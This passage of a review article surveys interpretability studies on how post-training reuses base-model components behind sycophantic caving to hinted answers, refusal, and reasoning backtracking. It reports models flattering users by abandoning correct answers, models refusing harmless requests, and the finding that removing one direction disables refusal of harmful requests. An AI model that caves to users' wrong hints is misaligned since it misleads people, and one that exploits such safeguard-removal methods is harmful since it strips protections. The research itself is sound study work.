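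A test in the opposite direction showed that copied weights can change the behaviour. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers from the SFT checkpoint into the base model raised the base model's rate in chat format from 21% to 57%, and copying all of the first 12 layers raised it to 90%. The copied weights also helped the base model answer questions in that format at all. Its uncued accuracy rose from 3% to 22% with the two layers' MLPs and to 72% with the 12 full layers.

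The restored heads still received input from finetuned layers (the $W\,\Delta h$ term in the earlier notation), so the result rules out changes in these heads' own weights as the main source of the difference, but not changes in their inputs.

### Why base models looked resistant in chat format

Researchers often compare a base model with its finetuned version using the finetuned model's chat template, which base models handle badly. In Gupta and colleagues' study, four of the six base models answered only 11–16% of questions correctly in that template without the cue, which left few right answers that the cue could make them abandon. Both versions can read plain text, so the researchers ran the comparison in plain text as well as in the chat template, using only questions that both versions got right without the cue.

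| Model | Plain text: questions | Caving, base → tuned | Chat format: questions | Caving, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 70% → 62% | 37 | 0% → 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 207 | 71% → 25% | 51 | 2% → 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 173 | 75% → 58% | 40 | 0% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 254 | 51% → 19% | 207 | 46% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 294 | 25% → 8% | 88 | 20% → 15% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 142 | 33% → 43% | 31 | 19% → 77% |

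In chat format, post-training seems to create the caving behaviour in the two Gemma models and Llama, and to increase it greatly in OLMo. In plain text, the Gemma and Llama base models already cave on about 70% of the questions, and post-training lowers that rate, though not significantly in the smaller Gemma. Post-training still raises OLMo's rate in plain text, but not significantly when the researchers score generated answers instead of comparing the logits of the option letters.

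The heads also seem to work in both the base and tuned models. Replacing the most effective attention layer's output with its output without the cue removed about half of the caving, 51% in base models reading plain text and 54% in tuned models reading chat format. These are averages over only five models, but they fit the idea that chat format hides a behaviour that already exists in the base model.

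### Two hundred ordinary examples

A small amount of training is enough to make the behaviour appear in chat format. Gupta and colleagues finetuned the Llama base model with LoRA on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. After 50 optimisation steps, the model picked the cued option on 86–94% of the fixed questions, up from roughly 20%. Tulu's SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples, picked it on 80%. The fixed questions are ones on which Meta's instruct model picks the cued option. On an unselected set, the lightly tuned model was still as susceptible as the SFT checkpoint (0.47).

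Patching the eight heads found in Meta's instruct model undid 54–73% of the lightly tuned model's switches, while patching random heads undid at most 3%. The light tuning evidently brought largely the same heads into use. Even training on 200 programming examples raised the switch rate to 81–91%, although the eight heads accounted for less of that effect (37–58%). Models can therefore start following hints in chat format without any training data that rewards agreement.

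Context alone produces part of this effect. On questions where a tuned model caves, adding eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate of caving from 22% to 69%. The effect was smaller on unselected questions, where susceptibility was 0.06 with no added text, 0.14 with the dialogue, and 0.04 with the same text stripped of its user and assistant roles. The roles therefore matter, but the dialogue has a much smaller effect than finetuning. The researchers also tried dialogues in which the user states a false fact, but they could not tell whether role markers alone would be enough because the base model almost never chose either the right option or the cued one.

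Adding one vector to the base model can make it pick the cued option at least as often as the finetuned model does. To compute the vector, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the last token of layer 12 over uncued prompts in each model, then subtracted the base model's average from the SFT checkpoint's. Adding this difference to the base model raised the rate at which it picked the cued option from 18% to 87%, compared with 78% for the SFT checkpoint. Adding a random vector of about the same length had no effect. None of the 120 test prompts were used to compute the difference, but 45 of them shared a question with a prompt that was.

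The direction comes from prompts without cues, so it cannot carry the hint itself. It probably puts the base model into a state in which its existing heads act on the hint. That state seems to involve more than general chat behaviour, because a direction computed from prompts that were not multiple-choice was similar (cosine about 0.7) but produced a caving rate of only 28%. The steered model also matched the SFT checkpoint less closely than its caving rate suggests, answering 40% of uncued questions correctly compared with the checkpoint's 79%.

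### What reinforcement learning adds

The base and SFT models differ greatly in how well they handle chat format. Checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning both handle it well, so they give a cleaner comparison. Gupta and colleagues made 13 such comparisons, covering Tulu 3 at two sizes and OLMo 2 at three. Susceptibility rose in 12 of them, and 11 of those increases remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The models did not become reliably less confident in their uncued answers, so growing uncertainty does not explain the rise.

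With suggested-answer cues of graded strength, susceptibility rose modestly in four models: by 0.075 in Tulu 8B, 0.074 in OLMo 7B, 0.015 in OLMo 13B and 0.031 in OLMo 32B. It changed by −0.001 in Tulu 70B, but reinforcement learning barely altered that model. Relative to the size of the weights, the update was 45 times smaller than in Tulu 8B. The Tulu 70B result is therefore not evidence for or against a similar effect in larger models.

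Meta's instruct model starts from the same base as Tulu 8B but was 0.15–0.16 less susceptible than Tulu's final checkpoint. This difference between the two training recipes is at least twice the rise during Tulu's last stage, so the final stage does not determine how susceptible an assistant ends up.

### Swapping attention patterns between stages

To find out what had changed inside the models, Gupta and colleagues used a form of cross-model patching. They ran each prompt through the DPO checkpoint and the final one, and recorded the attention patterns. Then they reran each checkpoint with the other's patterns in six middle layers, just below the first layer with a reader head. These are layers 10–15 in Tulu 8B and 12–17 in OLMo 7B. All other computation used the receiving model's own weights. With $S$ for susceptibility, the share of the stage difference that the swap moves is

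$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.40 and the final checkpoint has 0.46. If using the final checkpoint's attention patterns raises the DPO checkpoint's susceptibility to 0.44, then $M = 0.04/0.06$, or 67%.

On suggested-answer cues, the real swap moved 72–73% of the difference in Tulu and 61–62% in OLMo, and it worked in both directions. Uncued answers stayed correct. Each result is based on fewer than 60 questions. On two cue types that were not used to find the heads, the swap moved 48–78% of the difference in the three cases where the stages differed measurably.

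Any large disturbance might change a model's behaviour, so these experiments need controls. The researchers recorded their pass marks beforehand in a log without external timestamps, and they list 13 that their results missed. The table gives the main tests of the difference between training stages, including some that scale attention to the cue instead of swapping attention patterns.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Passed? |
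|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, first random layers | Middle layers move over twice as much as any control | Some controls in Tulu moved 63–74% | Not in Tulu |
| Swap, second random layers | Controls move less than 30% | All 80 results below 30% | Yes |
| Swap on new cues, first controls | Both controls move less than 30% | One Tulu control moved 47% | No |
| Swap on new cues, more controls | At least 90% of results below 30% | 45 of 48 below 30% | Yes |
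| Scaling attention in every layer | At least 60% moves in all four cases | One Tulu case moved 51% | No |
| Scaling attention in reader heads only | At least 60% moves | 36–37% in OLMo, none in Tulu | No |

The controls that failed in the first row all happened to include layer 17, which contains Tulu's main writer head. Swapping that layer alone moved 64–68% of the difference, and adding it to the six middle layers moved 88–89%. The second set of controls therefore left out layer 17 as well as the middle and reader layers. This correction is sensible, but the researchers discovered layer 17's role on the same questions they used for the retest. They also set the 90% mark for the new cues only after the first controls had failed. The results are better evidence for a change in the middle of the network than for one confined to six particular layers.

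### How a head can matter more with the same weights

A head's attention can change just because its input changes, so the researchers also swapped queries, keys and values separately between the two checkpoints. Swapping only the queries reproduced 54–57% of the difference between stages in OLMo and 46–50% in Tulu. In Tulu, swapping only the keys reproduced 35–45%, and swapping only the values reproduced 33–38%. The researchers had expected less than 30% for the values, so attention patterns don't fully explain the difference in Tulu. These shares need not add up to 100%, because each swap tests one component on its own.

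A small change in the query can have a systematic effect. If something adds a vector $\delta$ to a head's query, the unnormalised attention to position $j$ changes by the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $k_j$ is the key at that position. Every token whose key points along $\delta$ then receives more attention, on any prompt. In Tulu, one fixed shift per layer, the same for all prompts, worked as well as swapping the full queries (50–51%). In OLMo it moved only 23–24%, so there the change seems to depend more on the prompt.

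Gupta and colleagues also changed the strength of attention to the cue by multiplying it by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax renormalises the weights. With $\lambda = 1.3$, a head that gave the cue 10% of its attention gives it $0.13/(0.13+0.90)$, or 12.6%. They chose $\lambda$ so that the readers' attention to the cued letter matched the other checkpoint's, without looking at the answers. Scaling attention in the six middle layers shifted the answers by 75–99% of the difference between the checkpoints. Scaling it only in Tulu's reader heads changed their attention as intended but did not move the answers towards the other checkpoint's. The extra attention in those heads therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of changes elsewhere.

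In the base models too, raising the middle layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal level increased susceptibility, from 0.05 to 0.23 in Llama and from 0.02 to 0.32 in OLMo, although susceptibility in OLMo peaked slightly earlier. The pathway therefore exists before post-training, and more attention is enough to strengthen its effect.

Like other cross-model patching results, these don't identify the weights that reinforcement learning changed, which may be in earlier layers. The same pathway also carries good advice. In Gemma 2 2B, reducing attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal strength removed 75% of the caving that a wrong hint added and 76% of the accuracy that a correct hint added.

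### Opinion heads before and after instruction tuning

Patching the circuit has much less effect outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions with a stated user belief, it reversed 16% of Gemma 2 2B's switches, compared with at most 7% for random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best random set of heads. Patching had a larger effect when a user challenged a correct answer in a second turn, reversing 75% of the retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama, which fell short of the 50% pass mark.

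In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated two groups of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by patching activations from a plain multiple-choice question into two altered versions of it. One version added a wrong opinion from the user. The other swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter without adding an opinion. Heads after layer 16 mattered in both cases, so the paper calls them answer-retrieval heads. Some earlier heads mattered only when the user gave an opinion, and these are the opinion heads. Most of the strongest opinion heads generalised to open trivia questions, where eight of the top ten were the same as in multiple choice.

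The two studies are compatible because they test different heads and use different measures. Three of the six readers and writers that Gupta and colleagues use in Llama are in layers after 16, among the heads that retrieve answers. These heads may help select an option letter, which a free-form answer doesn't require. The measures can also give different results, because a head can rank equally high in two tasks but reverse few answers in one of them.

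Chen and colleagues then repeated their analysis in the base model. Patching a head undoes some share of the shift that the opinion (or letter) causes in the logit gap, and they used this share as the measure of the head's effect. They regressed the effects in the instruct model on those in the base model, so a slope of 1 means no overall change.

| Heads | Shared among the ten strongest | Correlation of effects | Slope | Average effect of the ten strongest, base → instruct |
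|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (opinion) | 7 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.051 → 0.116 |
| Late (answer retrieval) | 9 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.117 → 0.118 |

They conclude that post-training amplifies the opinion heads and leaves answer retrieval essentially unchanged. The last column probably overstates the growth, because choosing the strongest early heads in the instruct model favours heads that scored high there by chance. The slope does not depend on that choice, and noise in the base measurements would tend to lower the slope.

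Prompt format is a more serious problem because the base model read plain text while the instruct model kept its chat template. The growth could therefore come from the weights, the template or both. The opinion was worded the same way for both models ("The answer is" followed by a letter), but this removes only one difference. The template seems not to inflate every measurement, since the late heads' slope was 1.01, but it might still affect the early heads specifically.

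A stronger opinion head also does not necessarily make a model more sycophantic. In plain text, Llama gave in 75% of the time before instruction tuning and 58% after. Chen and colleagues compared the heads only on questions where both models give in, and measured each head's share of the shift. A head can therefore account for more of the shift on those questions even if the model gives in less often overall.

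### A retrieval circuit with larger margins

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) keeps the format fixed and uses plain lists of examples as prompts. Each line gives a sentence and a label, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model must label a new sentence. Heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class at its label. Heads in the upper layers, which the paper also calls readers, attend to labels with the same class as the new sentence and copy them. Other heads, the brakes, suppress the most recent label.

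This circuit also shows how a signal from elsewhere can switch a head on without changing its weights. When no label is repeated in the prompt, the readers in Qwen3 4B's base model attend mostly to the first token and copy little. Gao and Gao found a direction that distinguishes prompts with repeated labels from those without. They then disabled the heads that detect repetition and tested the direction on prompts without repeats. Adding it at the last token reduced one reader's attention to the first token from 91% to 37% and raised the right label by 0.58 nats relative to the wrong one (a nat is a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability).

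After several rounds of searching, the researchers had a circuit of 189 heads for the base model. They kept the same 189 heads in the instruct model and replaced every other head's output at the last token with its output from a different prompt. With invented labels, this raised the instruct model's preference for the right label by 0.43–1.29 nats compared with the full model, while keeping random sets of 189 heads lowered it by 0.66–1.15 nats. A circuit can outperform the full model because some of the heads it leaves out reduce the preference for the right label.

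With meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", Gao and Gao separated two influences by testing each prompt with the labels the right way round and then exchanged. If $m_{\text{nat}}$ and $m_{\text{flip}}$ are the margins in favour of the label that the examples support, then

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{nat}} + m_{\text{flip}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{m_{\text{nat}} - m_{\text{flip}}}{2},$$

where $R$ is the part that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the words' meaning. From the base to the instruct model, $R$ rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats and $P$ from 2.52 to 6.75. Both are about 2.5 times as large, so with exchanged labels they still almost cancel, leaving a margin of 0.35 nats in the base model and 0.55 in the instruct model. Gao and Gao had predicted that only $P$ would grow.

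The 189 heads kept 79% of $R$ in the instruct model, though the confidence interval is wide, from about 58% to 98%. A random set kept none. This shows that the base model's heads can still support most of the larger margin, but not that their own output became 2.5 times stronger. Because the test replaced heads only at the last token, the larger margin could also come from clearer information reaching the heads from the earlier examples, or from later MLPs amplifying the heads' output.

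A general sharpening of the model's predictions is a less likely explanation, because it should have increased the margins for invented labels too. Yet removing all heads at the last token reduced these margins by about the same amount in both models. For two kinds of invented label, the reductions were 0.69 and 0.95 nats in the base model and 0.60 and 1.00 nats in the instruct model.

Gao and Gao also conclude that post-training added braking outside the circuit. Removing the other heads in layers 16–27 increased $P$ by 4.9 nats in the instruct model, while removing the corresponding late heads in the base model increased it by about 2. The ratio is again about 2.5, so the brakes seem to have grown in proportion to the influences they oppose.

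## Refusal: inherited components and newly trained ones

Reuse is less obvious for refusal than for sycophancy, because a model that has only learned to continue text has no clear reason to decline a request. Researchers commonly assumed that refusal came entirely from finetuning. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made this assumption easier to test in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

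### Refusal before safety training

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were already selective.

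The researchers then computed a refusal direction for each version by subtracting its average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding either version's direction to the base model raised its refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction from the base model also eliminated most of its refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models.

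In LLaMA 1, adding the direction still caused refusals, but removing it didn't stop the base model from refusing. The base model gave short refusals, often saying that it didn't understand or didn't know how to help, whereas the chat version gave long moral explanations. Similar refusal rates can therefore come from different mechanisms, although LLaMA 1 is a weaker model whose answers are often confused.

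LLaMA 1 is the only one of the three models whose training data predate ChatGPT. The other two may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web, or from data their developers chose to include. Commenters on the post pointed out that the pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. If the same is true of Qwen 1.5, its finetuned version did inherit refusal from pretraining, but that pretraining already included some of what finetuning usually teaches.

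However, base models can refuse without having trained on chatbot transcripts. A follow-up test in the comments used Pythia 12B, whose training data also predate ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests after a bare "User" and "Assistant" prompt, and all of them after a prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, though in many of these refusals it again claimed incompetence. As with sycophancy, the base model's behaviour depends heavily on the prompt.

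A shared direction may also be only part of the mechanism. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered models along four distinct refusal directions and got refusals in different styles. A chat model could inherit one of these directions and acquire another in finetuning.

### How strongly the MLPs write towards refusal

Steering shows that a base model can act on a refusal direction, but not which components produce the refusal signal or how much finetuning strengthens them. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured this in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They first defined a score for how far a residual-stream vector $h$ favours refusal. With $z(h)$ for the logits that the unembedding matrix would produce from $h$ (after the final normalisation),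 $\mathcal{R}$ for a set of tokens typical of refusals and $\mathcal{C}$ for a set typical of compliance, the score is

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)} .$$

The refusal writing of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is the change it makes to this score,

$$\mathrm{RWS}_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(h_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just before the MLP adds its output and $h_\ell$ the stream just after. Weng and colleagues average this over harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones, and sum the differences over all layers. Suppose an MLP raises the score from 1 to 3 on harmful prompts and from −2 to −1.5 on harmless ones. It contributes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the sum. An MLP that raises the score by 2 on every prompt contributes nothing, because it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from others.

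The sum for the MLPs rose after post-training in all 18 pairs, while the sum for attention rose in 12. The ratio of the MLPs' writing towards refusal words to their writing towards matched control words rose from 1.10 to 4.20, so they had not simply started to write more strongly towards all words. By contrast, simple probes for harmful requests did not become systematically more accurate after post-training.

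But this comparison used a chat template only for the tuned models, so Weng and colleagues repeated it for six pairs, giving both versions the same plain text and measuring at the same token.

| Model | Summed MLP writing, base → tuned | Share of positive writing in the last quarter of layers | Relative depth of the strongest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% | 0.74 → 0.58 |
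| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% | 0.44 → 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% | 0.13 → 0.62 |

The writing increased in all six pairs, though only slightly in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 2. Five of the six base models already had a positive sum, which fits the finding that base models refuse selectively. In the first comparison, the median share of writing in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%, but with matched inputs the share rose in only two of the six models. The concentration in late layers therefore seems to depend partly on the chat template.

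The sum also combines the effect of new MLP weights ($\Delta W\,h$) with that of new input ($W\,\Delta h$), so a larger sum doesn't show that the weights changed. Patching activations in the tuned models shows that the input matters. When Weng and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B harmless prompts but inserted attention outputs from matching harmful ones, refusals rose from 14 to 58 out of 100. Restoring the original outputs of a few later MLPs brought refusals back down to 16. In Qwen3 8B the numbers were 11, 39 and 14, while refusals in Qwen3.5 9B hardly changed.

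The later MLPs evidently turn a signal from attention into refusal. To learn whether they could already do this before finetuning, researchers would have to feed the tuned model's attention outputs to the base model's MLPs. Without this test, the results are good evidence that finetuning strengthens refusal writing, but they don't show whether it does so through inherited weights or newly trained ones. Of the six models, Gemma 4 is the most likely to have acquired something new, because its base version wrote slightly against refusal.

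### Toxic components that DPO left in place

An earlier study of DPO did separate changes to a component's weights from changes to its input. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium produce less toxic text. An MLP's output is a sum $\sum_i m_i v_i$, in which neuron $i$ adds a vector $v_i$, set by its weights, scaled by a strength $m_i$ that depends on the input. The researchers found neurons whose vectors promote toxic words. DPO barely changed these vectors, but small changes elsewhere in the model shifted the residual stream so that the neurons were less active.

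Later work corrected the second half of this account. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) found that lower activity in the toxic neurons explained no more than about a quarter of the effect in any of four models. Most of the effect came from small shifts across many other neurons, some of which promoted toxic words less after training while others counteracted them more. The earlier study is still good evidence that an unwanted component can survive preference training, but the change in behaviour is much more widely distributed than its explanation implied.

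### Refusal circuits after three kinds of training

If safety training only strengthened one inherited circuit, different training methods should produce much the same result. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. The first was ordinary SFT on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, added a written explanation before each answer of why the request was safe or harmful.

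The third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \beta \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w|x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l|x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x)}{1 - p(y|x)} .$$

The responses $y_w$ and $y_l$ are as in DPO, and $p$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no reference model. It needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts, drawn from the same source as the safety prompts. The comparison with ORPO therefore changes the data as well as the objective.

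To find the circuits, they used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They replaced the harmful prompt's residual stream with the harmless prompt's, one layer at a time. They then measured how far this moved the logit gap between the most likely refusal and compliance tokens towards its value on the harmless prompt. In the five layers with the largest effects, they used a gradient approximation to choose the five most important heads, then patched those heads and the layers' MLPs directly. A positive effect means the component supports refusal, and a negative effect means it works against refusal.

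The table lists the main components in each circuit. The stability value is the average rank correlation between the original ranking of components and rankings from resampled prompts.

| Model | Method | Main components (effect) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) | 0.75 |
| Llama | Reasoning SFT | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | 0.81 |
| Llama | ORPO | spread over several MLPs | 0.63 |
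| Gemma | SFT | heads and MLPs with similar effects (+0.24 to +0.47) | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Reasoning SFT | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | 0.93 |
| Gemma | ORPO | heads and MLPs with similar effects (+0.24 to +0.47) | 0.39 |
| Qwen | SFT | late MLPs that support refusal | 0.79 |
| Qwen | Reasoning SFT | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | 0.90 |
| Qwen | ORPO | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) | 0.87 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal circuit in all three models. The circuits do differ, but the main thing the three reasoning circuits share is a reliance on MLPs, and Qwen relies on MLPs under every method. The most important MLP supports refusal in Llama and works against it in the other two. After reasoning training, Gemma and Qwen also write out their reasoning before they answer. Whether they refuse may then depend on that text, which makes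 their circuits hard to compare with those of models that answer immediately.

These results count against the idea that every method strengthens the same inherited circuit by a different amount. They are weaker evidence that finetuning created new structure, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't map the base models' circuits, and each method could have drawn on different components that already existed after pretraining. Head 25 in Llama even suggests inheritance, since it works against refusal after all three kinds of training (−0.33, −0.20 and −0.15). Separate training runs would be unlikely to give the same head this role unless something in the base model favoured it.

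Repeated training runs with the same method would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Some of the measurements are noisy. When the researchers ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice under the same conditions, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

### The last stretch of pretraining

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between Llama, Gemma and Qwen to architecture, but the three base models were also pretrained on different data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that even a small difference in pretraining data can change how later training affects refusal.

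The experiment used six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each copy was trained on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as general web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on preferences for helpful answers.

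After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. DPO training for helpfulness lowered these rates as a side effect, by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. The difference was similar when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors. Both copies answered about 59% of the arithmetic problems correctly, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. When the researchers repeated the DPO experiment with Pythia 1B, the rates fell by 25.3 and 10.5 points, respectively.

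The order of the training text also mattered. When a copy was trained on filtered web text and then safety text, DPO lowered its refusal by about 21 points, averaged over three tests. In the opposite order, the drop was about 36 points. Other text could help too. A copy trained last on synthetic educational text was statistically indistinguishable after DPO from the copy trained last on safety text. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to distinguish harmful requests.

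For a fully pretrained model, an extra 500 million tokens seem to make little difference. The safety copy's advantage fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion (with wide variation between runs) and about 0.5 at 4 trillion.

The difference between the copies is a form of inheritance that a list of shared components could miss. Lu and colleagues looked for the cause of this difference but did not find it. DPO changed the weights of both copies by almost exactly the same relative amount, and projecting their activations onto a refusal direction did not clearly separate them.

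## Reasoning training: reused directions and added computation

Reasoning models write out a long line of thought before they answer. They often backtrack, proposing an answer or a method, writing something like "Wait", and then trying another. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't normally backtrack before reasoning training, so this behavior is a good place to look for something the training added.

### A base-model direction that only the finetuned model acts on

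Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This is Llama 3.1 8B after distillation on reasoning text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had the distilled model respond to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtrack. They then ran the same text through the base model and computed

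$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_{10} \mid \text{8–13 tokens before backtracking}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{10} \mid \text{comparison positions in all the text}],$$

where $h_{10}$ is the residual stream at layer 10. The window usually falls at the start of the sentence before the backtracking, so the vector does not come from the word "Wait" itself.

A second vector, computed in the same way from the distilled model's own activations, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the first. Adding either vector made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often but had no such effect on the base model.

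Several control vectors, including one derived from sentences of ordinary deduction, had much weaker effects on the distilled model. Random noise also produced some extra "Wait"s in otherwise coherent text, so part of the behaviour may be a reaction to any disturbance. The base-derived vector doesn't directly raise the logits for "wait" or "but", so later layers have to convert it into those words.

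Ward and colleagues conclude that finetuning repurposed a direction that pretraining had built. The base model already has the direction, but only the finetuned model turns it into backtracking. This is good evidence that the direction predates finetuning, but weaker evidence that the computation that turns it into backtracking is new, because the researchers counted the words each model wrote instead of measuring how their probabilities changed. Suppose adding the direction's vector multiplies the odds of "Wait" by 20 in both models. If the probability starts at 1% in the finetuned model, it rises to about 17%, and the word soon appears. If it starts at 0.001% in the base model, it rises to 0.02%, and the model still looks unaffected. Finetuning would then have made "Wait" more likely in general, without changing how the model responds to the direction.

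The base model was also processing text that the distilled model had written. It may have represented an upcoming change of plan because the text made one predictable, and it might rarely form this representation when writing its own solutions.

The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is active in much text that contains no backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it represents something more abstract, which the two models use differently. Confidence is one candidate. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models follow at least half of their intermediate answers with a backtracking word, and that steering along a confidence direction changes the probability of such a word.

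### Steering a base model through a problem

A base model that doesn't write "Wait" might still carry out the steps of good reasoning when something prompts it to. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by steering base models throughout a solution and measuring how many more problems they solved.

The researchers first trained a very small sparse autoencoder, with 5–15 latents, on the reasoning model's activations averaged over each sentence. Each latent picks out a kind of step, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result. They then ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model, found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed, and used the most active latent at each one to identify the kind of step. Finally, they trained one steering vector per kind, along with a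 small network that sets its strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token.

Both models run side by side on each new problem. When they predict the same next token, the base model outputs it. When their predictions differ, the reasoning model's strongest latent selects a vector that steers the base model's prediction. The share of the gap recovered is the accuracy gained from steering divided by the accuracy gap between the reasoning model and the unsteered base model.

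The table gives accuracy on the competition problems in MATH500 and the average share recovered on three mathematics tests. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, while the R1-Distill models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. QwQ had both kinds of training.

| Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Average gap recovered | Tokens steered (MATH500) |
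|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ 0.5B | 27% | 36% | 37% | 95% | 6% |
| ORZ 1.5B | 39% | 55% | 59% | 81% | 5% |
| ORZ 7B | 64% | 76% | 88% | 62% | 6% |
| ORZ 32B | 61% | 82% | 96% | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 67% | 68% | 93% | −2% | 12% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 32% | 33% | 94% | −3% | 13% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 63% | 70% | 97% | 19% | 13% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61% | 66% | 98% | 20% | 23% |
| QwQ 32B | 61% | 66% | 98% | 20% | 23% |

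Venhoff and colleagues report that steering recovers an average of about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation, although the twelve distillation results average closer to 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The three 32B models make the best comparison because they share a base model, Qwen2.5 32B, and end with similar scores. Among these, steering recovers most of the gap for the model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

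The vectors and the timing both matter. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two tests. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse than no steering. Steering at random positions also made the base model worse in the 1.5B pair, but it still recovered 28% of the gap in the 32B pair.

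However, training a vector to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens is itself a small amount of finetuning, so success doesn't prove that the base model already had a mechanism for each kind of step. The method also recovered less of the gap on harder problems. In the two larger ORZ models, it recovered 88–94% on the school problems of GSM8K and 49–60% on the two sets of competition problems.

The low recovery for distillation could mean that the distilled models have new mechanisms, or that one vector per kind of step is too crude to reproduce their behavior. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Steering the base model of the 8B pair recovered nothing. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding, from the same pair, that the base model has a backtracking direction but does not use it.

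### Attention heads that enter the circuit

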